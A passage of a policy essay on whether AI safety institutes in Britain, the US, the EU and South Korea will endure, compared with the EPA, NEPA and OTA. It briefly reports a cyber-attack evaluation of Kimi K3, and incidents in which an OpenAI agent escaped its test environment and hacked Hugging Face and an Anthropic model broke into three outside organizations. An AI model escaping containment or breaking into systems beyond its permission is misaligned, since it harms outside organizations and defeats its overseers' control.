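The second, the last assessment the institute is known to have published, came out on 23 July 2026 and was updated on 12 August. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The testers asked it to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way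 in.

Both July reports were about Chinese models, so the June instruction may have applied mainly to American ones, or officials may have allowed exceptions. Even the reports on Chinese models had become narrower. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that they no longer covered propaganda and censorship. Khanna (2026) pointed out that the administration had told the institute, in its own AI plan, to study those subjects and publish the results where appropriate.

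Some joint work still appears. In late October the company Scale released DualChem, a set of tests for dangerous chemistry knowledge. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) calls it Scale's first benchmark from its partnership with the institute. DualChem gives agencies a way to measure risk, but it does not replace the institute's own reports on particular models.

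### Money and the White House

An Associated Press story of 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts the institute's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026 and British funding at almost six times as much. Its US figure is higher because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. The published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit the British institute with finding several weaknesses and the American one with none.

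The institute has also moved closer to the president's staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to transfer three of the institute's senior officials. The three would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In about April, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the institute. Two former government officials said that, by the time of the Associated Press story, the institute's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

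Critics fear that political staff could alter or bury the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Supporters answer that closeness to Trump could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to decision-makers. This is a reasonable answer to Transformer's complaint that the institute had expertise but no influence. So far, though, the institute has lost two directors and stopped publishing as the White House has become more involved, and any lasting increase in funding would have to come from Congress.

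On 4 October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced another body for AI policy, the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). Open Magazine describes its job as coordinating federal work on AI and dealing with industry and public groups. That month he also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar". The Force rests on presidential authority, so a successor could dissolve it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order. In September Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but by November his administration had not explained who would check that they complied.

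### Attempts to write the institute into law

In 2026 the institute had an appropriation but no statute of its own. The Office of Technology Assessment has been in the opposite position since 1995, when it lost its funding but kept its statute. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give the institute a statute and a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

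The text is in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). Its main provisions are:

- **Testing.** The director must set up a process for voluntary agreements with developers, and must evaluate both American models and those of foreign adversaries.
- **Powers.** The director gets no authority to make or enforce rules. No government may use information that a company supplies to regulate the related activity.
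- **Publication.** The director "may" publish evaluations, but does not have to.
- **Access to the White House.** The director must have a place in any White House process on AI policy, and can send findings directly to the National Security Council.
- **Staff.** The Commerce Department can hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal limits on federal pay.
- **Duration.** The section expires five years after it becomes law.

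Under the bill, a commerce secretary could no longer close the institute alone. But the bill would add little to the institute's authority, and because publication would be optional, it would not have prevented the pause of June 2026. Its expiry date sets the bill apart from NEPA and the Clean Air Act amendments. Supporters of the institute would have to win a new vote within five years, perhaps when fewer people are paying attention to AI.

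The bill authorizes $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, twice the institute's 2026 appropriation. An authorization only permits spending, so the institute would still need a yearly appropriation. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called the amount "insufficient" for so many duties. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he offered and then withdrew an amendment to raise it to $100 million, saying nobody yet knew the right figure. Transformer's sources instead cited a House rule that limited how much a bill could authorize, in this case to $20 million.

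The figure of $100 million came from a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act, by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would move the institute out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire one of these auditors but would not have to follow its advice. The draft would also preempt many state AI laws. Most Democrats thought the preemption too broad, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress, and its sponsors began offering pieces of it separately.

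One of those pieces, the FRONTIER Act, proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would put duties on companies, whereas the AI Security and Innovation Act deals with the institute.

| Bill | Main effect | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Gives the institute a statute and authorizes $20 million a year | Approved by the House Science Committee, 25 June 2026 |
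| Great American AI Act | Authorizes $100 million, licenses auditors, preempts many state laws | Published as a draft in June 2026, still not introduced in July |
| FRONTIER Act | Requires audits and transparency reports | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |

None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that nothing may happen until a frightening event creates sudden interest in strengthening the institute. If he is right, the bills may matter most as proposals ready for the next policy window.

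### State laws and preemption

State legislatures have gone further than Congress and put binding duties on the largest AI developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describe three such laws:

- **California.** Since January 2026, SB 53 has required developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days.
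- **New York.** From 1 January 2027, the RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.
- **Illinois.** SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

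Unlike the institute's agreements, these laws carry penalties. But no state has a testing body with the institute's expertise or access to unreleased models, so state officials will depend heavily on what companies and auditors tell them.

Federal preemption could remove these duties. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) identifies Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as one of the officials pressing Congress for preemption. AI companies have the same practical reason to want a single national rule that carmakers had in the 1960s. The Great American AI Act proposed trading many state laws for some federal oversight of frontier models. But the White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, so it may prefer preemption with few federal duties.

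The Noise Control Act shows the risk of such bargains, because its preemption of state limits stayed in force after the federal noise office closed. If Congress preempted state AI laws and later stopped funding the institute, developers could likewise be free of state rules, with nobody in the federal government to test their models.

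## AI bodies with a basis in law

Unlike Britain and the United States, the European Union and South Korea wrote their AI bodies into law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can use its AI Office to demand documents from developers, test their models, and order a model off the European market. South Korea's AI Safety Institute appears in the country's AI Basic Act but has no comparable powers. Both bodies belong, with the British and US institutes, to an international network that has no legal basis.

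### How the AI Office began

The AI Office was created by executive action. The European Commission's *Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed it inside the Commission's digital policy department, with staff and money taken from existing programs. The Commission wanted the office to be working before the EU AI Act became law, and it kept the option of revising the decision afterward.

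The AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, is the equivalent of a statute. It was adopted by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, and the Commission cannot repeal it alone. The Act gives the main powers over AI models to the Commission as a whole. A future Commission could therefore reorganize its AI Office, but the powers would remain, much as EPA administrators could close offices without changing the agency's legal duties.

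The Act's history fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. The Commission had proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT, so when concern rose in 2023, legislators could add rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, to an existing bill. Leicht writes that safety advocates in Europe mainly pushed for those rules. Neither Britain nor the United States had a comparable bill close to passing.

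### What developers must do

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documents, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also deal with "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes these as large-scale harms such as chemical or biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

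These duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime, its staff held technical discussions with developers, and most of the relevant companies signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and names Meta as the most prominent company that did not sign.

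### From a request to a fine

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to take a developer through four steps:

1. **Documents.** Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can ask for the developer's technical documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must set a deadline and state the possible fines.
2. **Testing.** If the documents are insufficient, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or bring in independent experts. The developer must provide access, including to source code if asked.
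3. **Changes.** Under Article 93 the Commission can require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that the tests found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers its own remedy for a systemic risk, the Commission can accept it and make it binding.
4. **Fines.** Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

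The EU's rules on access to AI models are unusually strong. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and can extend to everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also require the developer to turn off logging so the developer cannot watch what the testers do.

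The 3% ceiling exceeds €15 million once a company's turnover passes €500 million. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, Christoph puts the ceiling at more than €9 billion. Christoph also gives a lower ceiling of 1% for refusing to provide information or access, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for those offenses as for breaking the Act's other rules on models.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a violation.

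Unlike the British institute, the EU can therefore act against a model it considers too dangerous even if the developer disagrees. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and the Commission is allowed, but not required, to take any of the four steps. People can report violations through an online complaint tool, but the Act has no equivalent of the citizen suit that forced the EPA to set a standard for lead.

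### The first four months

The office used the first of these powers quickly. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates its first formal requests to 24 August 2026. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives 1 September as the date of the letters, but Mätzler's firm represents developers and is better placed to know. Some questions dealt with safety and others with copyright and training data, the latter especially at companies that had avoided the earlier voluntary talks.

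The office also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organizations. Both companies had volunteered documents that the office found insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman's September warning that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models."

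Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, probably because both happened during the companies' own tests, while much of the Act concerns products on the European market. A narrow reading would weaken the office's authority before release, when testing could prevent the most harm.

The office's known enforcement so far consists of requests for information, which is not yet a sign of weakness. Christoph points out that when the Commission began enforcing its law on large online platforms in 2023, it opened cases against several companies but fined none in the first year. It has not yet shown that it would order an American company to withdraw a popular model.

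### Staff and expertise

In May 2024 the Commission said the office would have more than 140 employees (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). Hiring started slowly, but the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, later confirmed to a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Many of the others work on research funding, innovation or other parts of the Act.

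Just before enforcement began, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that would use the new powers. Three days later, McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even with the additions, the EU would have fewer people on this work than the British institute, which has more than 100 technical staff.

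Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the office's hiring problems to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to recruit from across the member states. Christoph cites a report by the group Pour Demain that called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Outside experts can fill some of the gap, and the office has a scientific panel of 60. But few people can evaluate the most advanced models, and many of them have worked with AI companies. The Commission must take into account any contracts an expert has had with a developer in the previous 12 months.

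### What the 2026 amendment changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the AI Act, and the result became law in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The rules for uses like these were due in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027. The rules for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules moved from August 2027 to August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, concludes that it rolled back nothing already in force. That is nearly right, but companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it, and now they only have to support their learning.

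The same amendment made the AI Office stronger in several ways:

- The office alone now supervises most AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include some systems used by police, border authorities and banks.
- When it investigates these products, its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms.
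- It can recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules.
- The Act now says that the office "shall be allocated adequate resources".

The promise of resources applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the office still depends on the EU's yearly budget, much as a US agency depends on its appropriation. The office also now has more companies and products to supervise.

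### South Korea's institute

South Korea set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, a month before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act (Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). As in Europe, the legislature gave the body a legal basis after the government had created it. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026 with a one-year grace period (Chung 2026, *APAA e-Newsletter*). Officials called the Act's safety duties for frontier AI a world first (Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*), although the EU's duties for the most advanced models had applied since August 2025.

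Article 12 of the Act provides for the institute, which makes it more than a single minister's project. But the article, as passed in 2024, permits the science minister to run such an institute and does not require it, so a later minister could close it without any repeal by the legislature. The institute does not enforce the Act; the science minister does, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

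Article 12 also leaves it unclear what the institute may test. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the Washington think tank ITIF urged the legislature to amend the article so that the institute could evaluate AI systems already in use, monitor failures and publish its findings. ITIF wanted such testing to replace rules based on how much computing power a developer had used. Without this change, the institute's legal basis will help it survive formally more than it will add to its authority.

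### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The AI Office represents the Commission. At the meeting, the members presented their first joint test, of a Meta model, meant to help make their methods more consistent.

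By May 2026 the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Like the new British and US names, the new name leaves out "safety" and describes a more technical purpose. Christoph reports that the members are developing shared approaches to testing methods and documentation. If they succeed, a regulator in one country could use test results from another, and developers would have less reason to complain about repeating the same work.

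The network's technical focus probably made it easier for the United States to remain a member after its own institute stopped promoting similar bodies abroad. But the network cannot compel its members to do anything. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to keep new models from the British testers, even though the United States was a member.

### Whether legal powers attract political attack

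Leicht argues that AI institutes have mostly stayed out of partisan fights, except where governments gave them controversial rules to enforce. His example is the AI Office, which receives criticism meant for the AI Act. The Act covers far more than advanced models, and Leicht considers it very unpopular in the member states that matter most for AI. The office may therefore make enemies over provisions that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

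The 2026 amendment gives this argument some support, since the EU postponed a central part of the Act before it had applied. The official explanation, that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, was at least partly true. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their point of contact, according to Gao (高) (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Act also risks attack from abroad. McNeil notes that large EU antitrust fines on American technology companies have irked Trump, and a fine under the AI Act could easily do the same.

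However, the law that postponed the high-risk rules also gave the office more power. Some critics in 2026 said the office did too little. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog and urged the office to use its powers more actively. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of a conservative group, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models.

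A lack of powers has not kept other institutes safe either. The US institute could not compel companies to do anything, yet it narrowly escaped deep cuts in 2025 and lost two directors in 2026. The European case suggests that opposition depends heavily on who bears the costs. The postponed rules would have affected businesses across the economy, while the rules on general-purpose models apply to a few dozen developers, most of which had already agreed to a code of practice. Those developers may become much more hostile once the Commission fines one of them or orders a model off the market.

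## What the lasting institutions had that the others lacked

NEPA, the EPA and the Clean Air Act amendments have existed for about 56 years. The federal noise office lasted about ten years, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) lasted 23. The oldest AI institutes are three years old. It is too early to say whether they will last, but we can already check whether they have the features that seem to have helped the older institutions.

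| Institution | Legal basis | Mandatory duties | Outside enforcers | Funding | Organized supporters | Visible results | Formal survival | Working capacity | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEPA | Statute | Impact statements | Groups using judicial review | Spread across agencies | Environmental law groups | Published reviews, halted projects | Yes | Varies by agency | Much weaker since 2025 |
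| EPA | Reorganization plan, ratified in 1984 | Many, in separate statutes | Groups and states that sue | $8.82 billion in 2026 | Environmental groups, states that get grants | Cleaner air and water | Yes | Much weaker since 2025 | Weaker, with court rulings to come |
| Clean Air Act amendments | Statute | Air standards, review of state plans | Citizen suits | Through the EPA and states | Health and environmental groups | Cleaner cars, fewer early deaths | Yes | Follows the EPA's | Strong for smog and soot, in doubt for greenhouse gases |
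| Noise office | Statute | Limits on major noise sources | Citizen suits, rarely used | Ended in the early 1980s | Very few | Hard to notice | Law only | None | Old limits, barely enforced |
| OTA | Statute | Studies for Congress | None | Ended in 1995 | Some members of Congress, scientists | About 750 publications | Law only | None | None over policy |
| British institute | Executive action | None | None | £66 million to £80 million a year | AI researchers, some officials | Weaknesses that companies fixed | Yes | Good and growing | None over companies |
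| US institute | Executive action | None | None | About $10 million a year | AI researchers, members of both parties | Few since July 2026 | Yes | Weak | None over companies |
| EU AI Office | Executive decision, powers in the AI Act | None to use its powers | Complaints only | EU budget | Some legislators, safety advocates | Requests to over 30 companies | Yes | Short of specialists | Strong on paper, little used |
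| South Korean institute | Government decision, then a permissive statute | None | None | Government budget | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | None over companies |

The last three columns are judgments about late 2026.

### The EPA in December 1973

The best comparison for the British and US institutes is the EPA at the same age. In December 1973 the EPA had about 9,000 employees. It had set national air quality standards and banned most uses of DDT, and Congress had given it a much stronger water pollution law in 1972.

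The agency did not look secure, however. A court had ordered it to reconsider its refusal to give carmakers more time, and the oil embargo had just made fuel more urgent than smog. Ruckelshaus had left in April, and Russell Train did not replace him for more than four months. The US institute's lack of a permanent director is therefore not, by itself, a sign that it will fail.

The difference in authority between the EPA and the British and US AI institutes is more important than the difference in size. In 1973 the EPA could take polluters to court, and environmental groups could sue it for missing a deadline. The institutes cannot make a company do anything, and nobody can sue them for failing to test a model. The EPA was also far larger than either institute is now, but testing models takes fewer people than policing factories and sewage plants.

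Lasting three years is weak evidence of durability. The noise office and OTA were both still open after three years, and so was the Office of Economic Opportunity, the anti-poverty agency that Downs expected to persist.

### How often agencies survive

The best-known evidence that agencies rarely close comes from the political scientist Herbert Kaufman, who reported in 1976 that only about 15% of the federal agencies that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973. In all, 27 of the 421 agencies in the study had closed.

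*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) showed that Kaufman's method missed many closures. Kaufman looked at two years half a century apart, so he did not count agencies that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950. He also left out agencies outside the executive departments. Lewis listed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by 1997. That is 59%, although the article gives 62%.

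Lewis returned to nearly the same data in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004) to estimate how an agency's features affect its lifespan. The model uses this formula:

S(t) = 1 − Φ[(ln t − μ) / σ]

S(t) is the chance that an agency survives at least t years, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The value of μ is higher for agencies with features associated with longer survival, and σ, the spread, is 1.39. For a permanent agency that a president or department created, with no regulatory role and none of the other features in the model, μ is 2.26. These values give it an 80% chance of surviving three years and a 12% chance of surviving fifty, so even a poorly protected agency would probably still exist at the age the British and US institutes have reached.

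Carpenter and Lewis (2004) argue in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that an agency's risk of being closed does not simply fall from its first year onward, because politicians close an agency only after they have learned about it. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Eric Patashnik cited a related study of government programs by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell. It found that a program has a 4% to 5% chance of changing fundamentally or ending in each of its first ten years, or 34% to 40% over the decade.

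All these studies deal mainly with formal survival, and even that is hard to define. Lewis counts an agency as ended if it closes completely, or if its name, location and functions all change. By this rule the US institute has survived both renamings, because it never left the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Great American AI Act would move it out of that agency and give it new work. With another new name, it would then count as ended, even though the bill would strengthen it. In a similar example from Lewis, the creation of the Drug Enforcement Administration ended four narcotics agencies but gave people who wanted stricter enforcement a stronger agency.

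### The windows of 1970 and 2023

The founders of the environmental institutions had several advantages. Fifteen years of earlier air pollution laws had shown Muskie's committee what did not work, and voters could see and smell the pollution. The rivalry between Muskie and Nixon made the law stricter, and industry had unusually little influence.

In 2023 the EU had an AI bill to build on, but Britain and the United States did not. The harms that advocates feared most were still in the future, and no two rival politicians competed to propose stronger AI safety measures. The leading companies offered voluntary testing, which governments could announce without passing legislation.

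Conditions in late 2026 look more like those of 1970 in some ways. AI models have broken into real organizations' systems, Congress has several draft bills, and a House of Commons committee has listed the powers that Britain lacks. But political parties are still not competing to pass the strictest law.

### A founding statute

A founding statute from Congress is neither necessary nor sufficient for an institution to last, although it is the simplest explanation for why some of these did. The EPA began under a reorganization plan and has outlived the noise office and OTA, which both had statutes from the start or soon after.

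Agencies created by statute tend to last longer than those created by executive action. Lewis estimated in 2002 that they were about half as likely to end in a given year, although Kaufman had found no difference. In the 2004 study, a statute raised an agency's chance of surviving fifty years by 20 to 30 percentage points. Lewis counts reorganization plans as executive action, so the EPA, which was created by one, is an exception to the pattern.

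The laws the EPA came to enforce gave it the firmer legal basis that its founding document lacked, which helps explain the exception. The AI Act did the same for the EU AI Office.

The noise office and OTA could still return because their statutes remained, as the July 2026 court ruling on noise showed. If a British prime minister closed the AI Security Institute, no comparable law would remain for a court to enforce or a later government to fund.

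### Duties that outsiders can enforce

A mandatory duty helped an institution most when people outside government could sue to enforce it, because courts could then make reluctant officials comply. Federal agencies that took NEPA lightly at first became careful after judges began stopping projects. A lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council forced the EPA to set a lead standard the agency did not want.

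The Noise Control Act also had duties and a citizen-suit clause, but no well-funded group sued when the EPA dropped its noise work in 1982. So this protection has three parts: a clear duty, access to a court, and an organization with the money and interest to sue. Of the five American institutions from the 1970s, the three that lasted had all three parts. The noise office had only the first two, and OTA had none.

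This explanation fits the cases better than a founding statute does, but lawyers' groups and their donors chose causes that many people already cared about. The lawsuits may have protected NEPA and the Clean Air Act, or they may partly have reflected public support that would have protected both laws anyway. The lawsuit over lead pollution is good evidence that lawsuits had an effect of their own, because the EPA had already decided against setting a lead standard.

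Lawsuits also protect an agency's legal authority better than its ability to do its work. A judge can order the EPA to write a rule but cannot easily make Congress pay for the scientists who would write it. And Congress can weaken enforcement of a legal duty without repealing it, as it did with NEPA in December 2026.

None of the AI bodies has this protection. The EU AI Office comes closest, because the companies it supervises have binding duties, but the AI Act does not let citizens sue to make the Commission enforce them.

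### Investment made in reliance on the rules

Companies that have already paid to comply with a rule may stop wanting to abolish it. Patashnik makes a broader version of this argument in *Reforms at Risk*, which follows reforms in taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, emissions trading, welfare and government purchasing. Patashnik argues that the reforms that lasted broke up the old arrangement among officials and interest groups and changed the politics around it.

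These reforms were hard to sustain because they were meant to benefit the general public and often had no powerful group behind them, as Kelman (2008) explains in *How to sustain reforms*. Kamarck, who ran the Clinton administration's program for reforming government, adds in *Reinventing Reform*, a review of the book, that reform is nearly always unpopular at first because it disturbs existing power. By the time the benefits appear, the politicians responsible have often left office.

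Some of the environmental changes fit Patashnik's argument. Pesticide registration moved to the EPA from a department that also promoted farming. After the car standards led manufacturers to redesign their engines and gas stations to install pumps for unleaded fuel, going back would have saved them little.

But this protection came slowly. Carmakers used every opportunity to delay the standards between 1972 and 1977, so the law was most at risk before the investment could protect it. NEPA also lasted without any comparable private investment, so a law doesn't need companies to rely on it in order to last.

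In 1981 railroads and manufacturers defended federal preemption but not the noise office. Companies that rely on a rule will defend it, but that may do little to help the agency that enforces it.

AI companies have spent money on testing and safety plans, but little of that spending depends on a particular government body, and they could continue the same work if the British institute closed. Illinois may create a stronger interest in preserving its law from 2028, when frontier developers will need yearly independent audits. The auditors will then have a reason to oppose repeal, because their business will depend on the law.

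### Organized beneficiaries

OTA's closure suggests that an institution needs supporters who would miss it. *Policy networks and the US congressional efforts* (2012) compares OTA with three other agencies that Congress tried to close in the 1980s or 1990s. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had regulated airlines, and the Interstate Commerce Commission, which had regulated railroads and trucking, but failed to abolish the National Endowment for the Arts. The article argues that an active network of people and groups around an agency helps it resist closure.

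The EPA had the support of states that wanted its grants and of advocacy groups with large memberships, while the noise office and the Office of Technology Assessment had few people to defend them.

This explanation is easy to apply too generously, because a network looks strong after it has won. The EPA's case avoids some of that problem because different parts of the same agency fared differently. Grants have a clear group of recipients and survived several attempts to cut them. Scientists and health groups supported the research office, but no state budgets depended on it, and Zeldin closed it.

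Supporters may matter even more in Britain than in the United States. Lewis cites Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell's argument that legal structure gives a policy weaker protection in parliamentary systems with two main parties, because a new majority can change the law fairly easily. Politicians there who want a policy to last therefore deliver its benefits early, spread them widely and help its beneficiaries organize.

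By that standard the British institute has made some progress. AI companies get free expert testing, and ministers and security officials get information they could not easily produce themselves. But this is a small group, and the companies' support depends on whether they like the terms. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access first. The public benefits if testing prevents a disaster, but people rarely organize to defend an institution for preventing one.

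### Support in both parties

Political opponents are a serious danger to agencies. In Lewis's 2002 study, an agency's yearly risk of ending rose by about 67% when the president was from a different party than the president in office at its founding. The risk roughly doubled when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. The US institute has faced both conditions since January 2025, which together would more than triple its risk. Its survival under Trump is therefore more impressive than its age alone suggests.

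This measure works poorly for the EPA. Nixon was a Republican, so Reagan and Trump count as presidents from the friendly party, yet all four major attempts to cut the agency came from Republicans. The party had changed its position on the environment since 1970.

*Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, by Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts, uses survey data to trace when environmentalism became partisan. In the mid-to-late 1970s, Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say that the government spent too little on the environment. The gap closed during the 1980s, and in 1990 more than 70% of each party wanted more spending. Republican support then fell sharply. On similar Gallup questions, the gap grew from 15 points in 1997 to over 50 in 2021.

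The environment did not become a partisan issue everywhere. In a 2021 Pew survey of 17 wealthy countries and territories, seven had no significant gap between left and right on it, and the American gap was almost twice as large as any other. France and South Korea were about as divided overall as the United States but had almost no partisan gap on the environment. Heninger concludes that particular decisions caused the American split and that it was avoidable.

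In Heninger's account, summarized in *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, climate scientists and environmentalists sought Democratic allies in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who were still willing to listen. The Clinton administration then proposed an energy tax in 1993 and signed the Kyoto climate treaty, which the Senate was unlikely to ratify. These failures gave fossil fuel companies an opening to win over Republicans.

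*A Review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"*, posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the partisan split occurred but finds little evidence that the movement's choices caused it. It suggests instead that by the 1990s climate policy threatened the profits of fossil fuel companies, which were powerful enough to win a party's support whatever environmentalists did. This is at least as plausible as Heninger's account, which shows that the timing and the American case are unusual, but not that friendlier relations with Republicans would have outweighed the companies' interest.

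The effects of the partisan split are clearer than its causes. According to AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?*, Congress passed most of the major environmental laws between the 1960s and the 1980s. The Senate unanimously ratified four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but it did not ratify four others that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001. Presidents increasingly reversed one another's policies, for example by joining, leaving and rejoining the Paris climate agreement. The paper also said that Republican administrations had not managed to shrink the EPA, which was fair before Zeldin's staff cuts.

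Bipartisan support does not explain formal survival very well. The EPA survived long after it lost that support. The noise office and OTA both began with it but still closed, the noise office in a decade when Republican voters were becoming more favorable to environmental spending. Bipartisan support better explains why an institution's capacity and authority stay steady from one president to the next.

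In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger advises people concerned about AI safety to find allies in both parties, avoid badly drafted bills and stay out of unrelated disputes. He also warns against drawing too much from a single movement. Some of the AI institutes' experience supports the advice about unrelated disputes. The British and US institutes both narrowed their work toward security, which governments of different parties wanted. The House Science Committee's unanimous vote in June suggests that the US institute has not yet become a partisan cause, but the bill was easy to support because it included no new powers over companies.

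### Whether to build institutions or rules first

Advocates of AI safety disagree about how to use a policy window. In a December 2024 essay, Leicht argues for starting with institutions. Leicht argues that early attempts at binding rules had poor results and also weakened advocates' position in two ways. California's SB 1047, a bill to put safety duties on frontier developers, failed that year and left behind an organized opposition that would assemble faster next time. Some advocates had also given warnings about AI-designed pathogens that went beyond the evidence available at the time, which hurt their credibility.

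An institute makes fewer enemies than binding rules would, and it builds expertise. Leicht expects politicians to listen to its recommendations when the risks become more concrete and there is another chance to act. He admits that the argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, with no smaller accidents to prompt action. Someone who thought 2023 was the only chance should have pushed harder for binding rules.

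Watney, who works at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder of AI policy work, reaches a similar view in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*. He notes that Congress created NASA within a year of the Soviet launch of Sputnik, and he expects AI policy to change in similar bursts. In the meantime, he wants institutions that can judge new evidence, along with draft laws ready for use. He estimates that the US institute would need about $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI plan, more than eight times its appropriation. He thinks the main obstacles are inertia and low public attention, which determined advocates could overcome.

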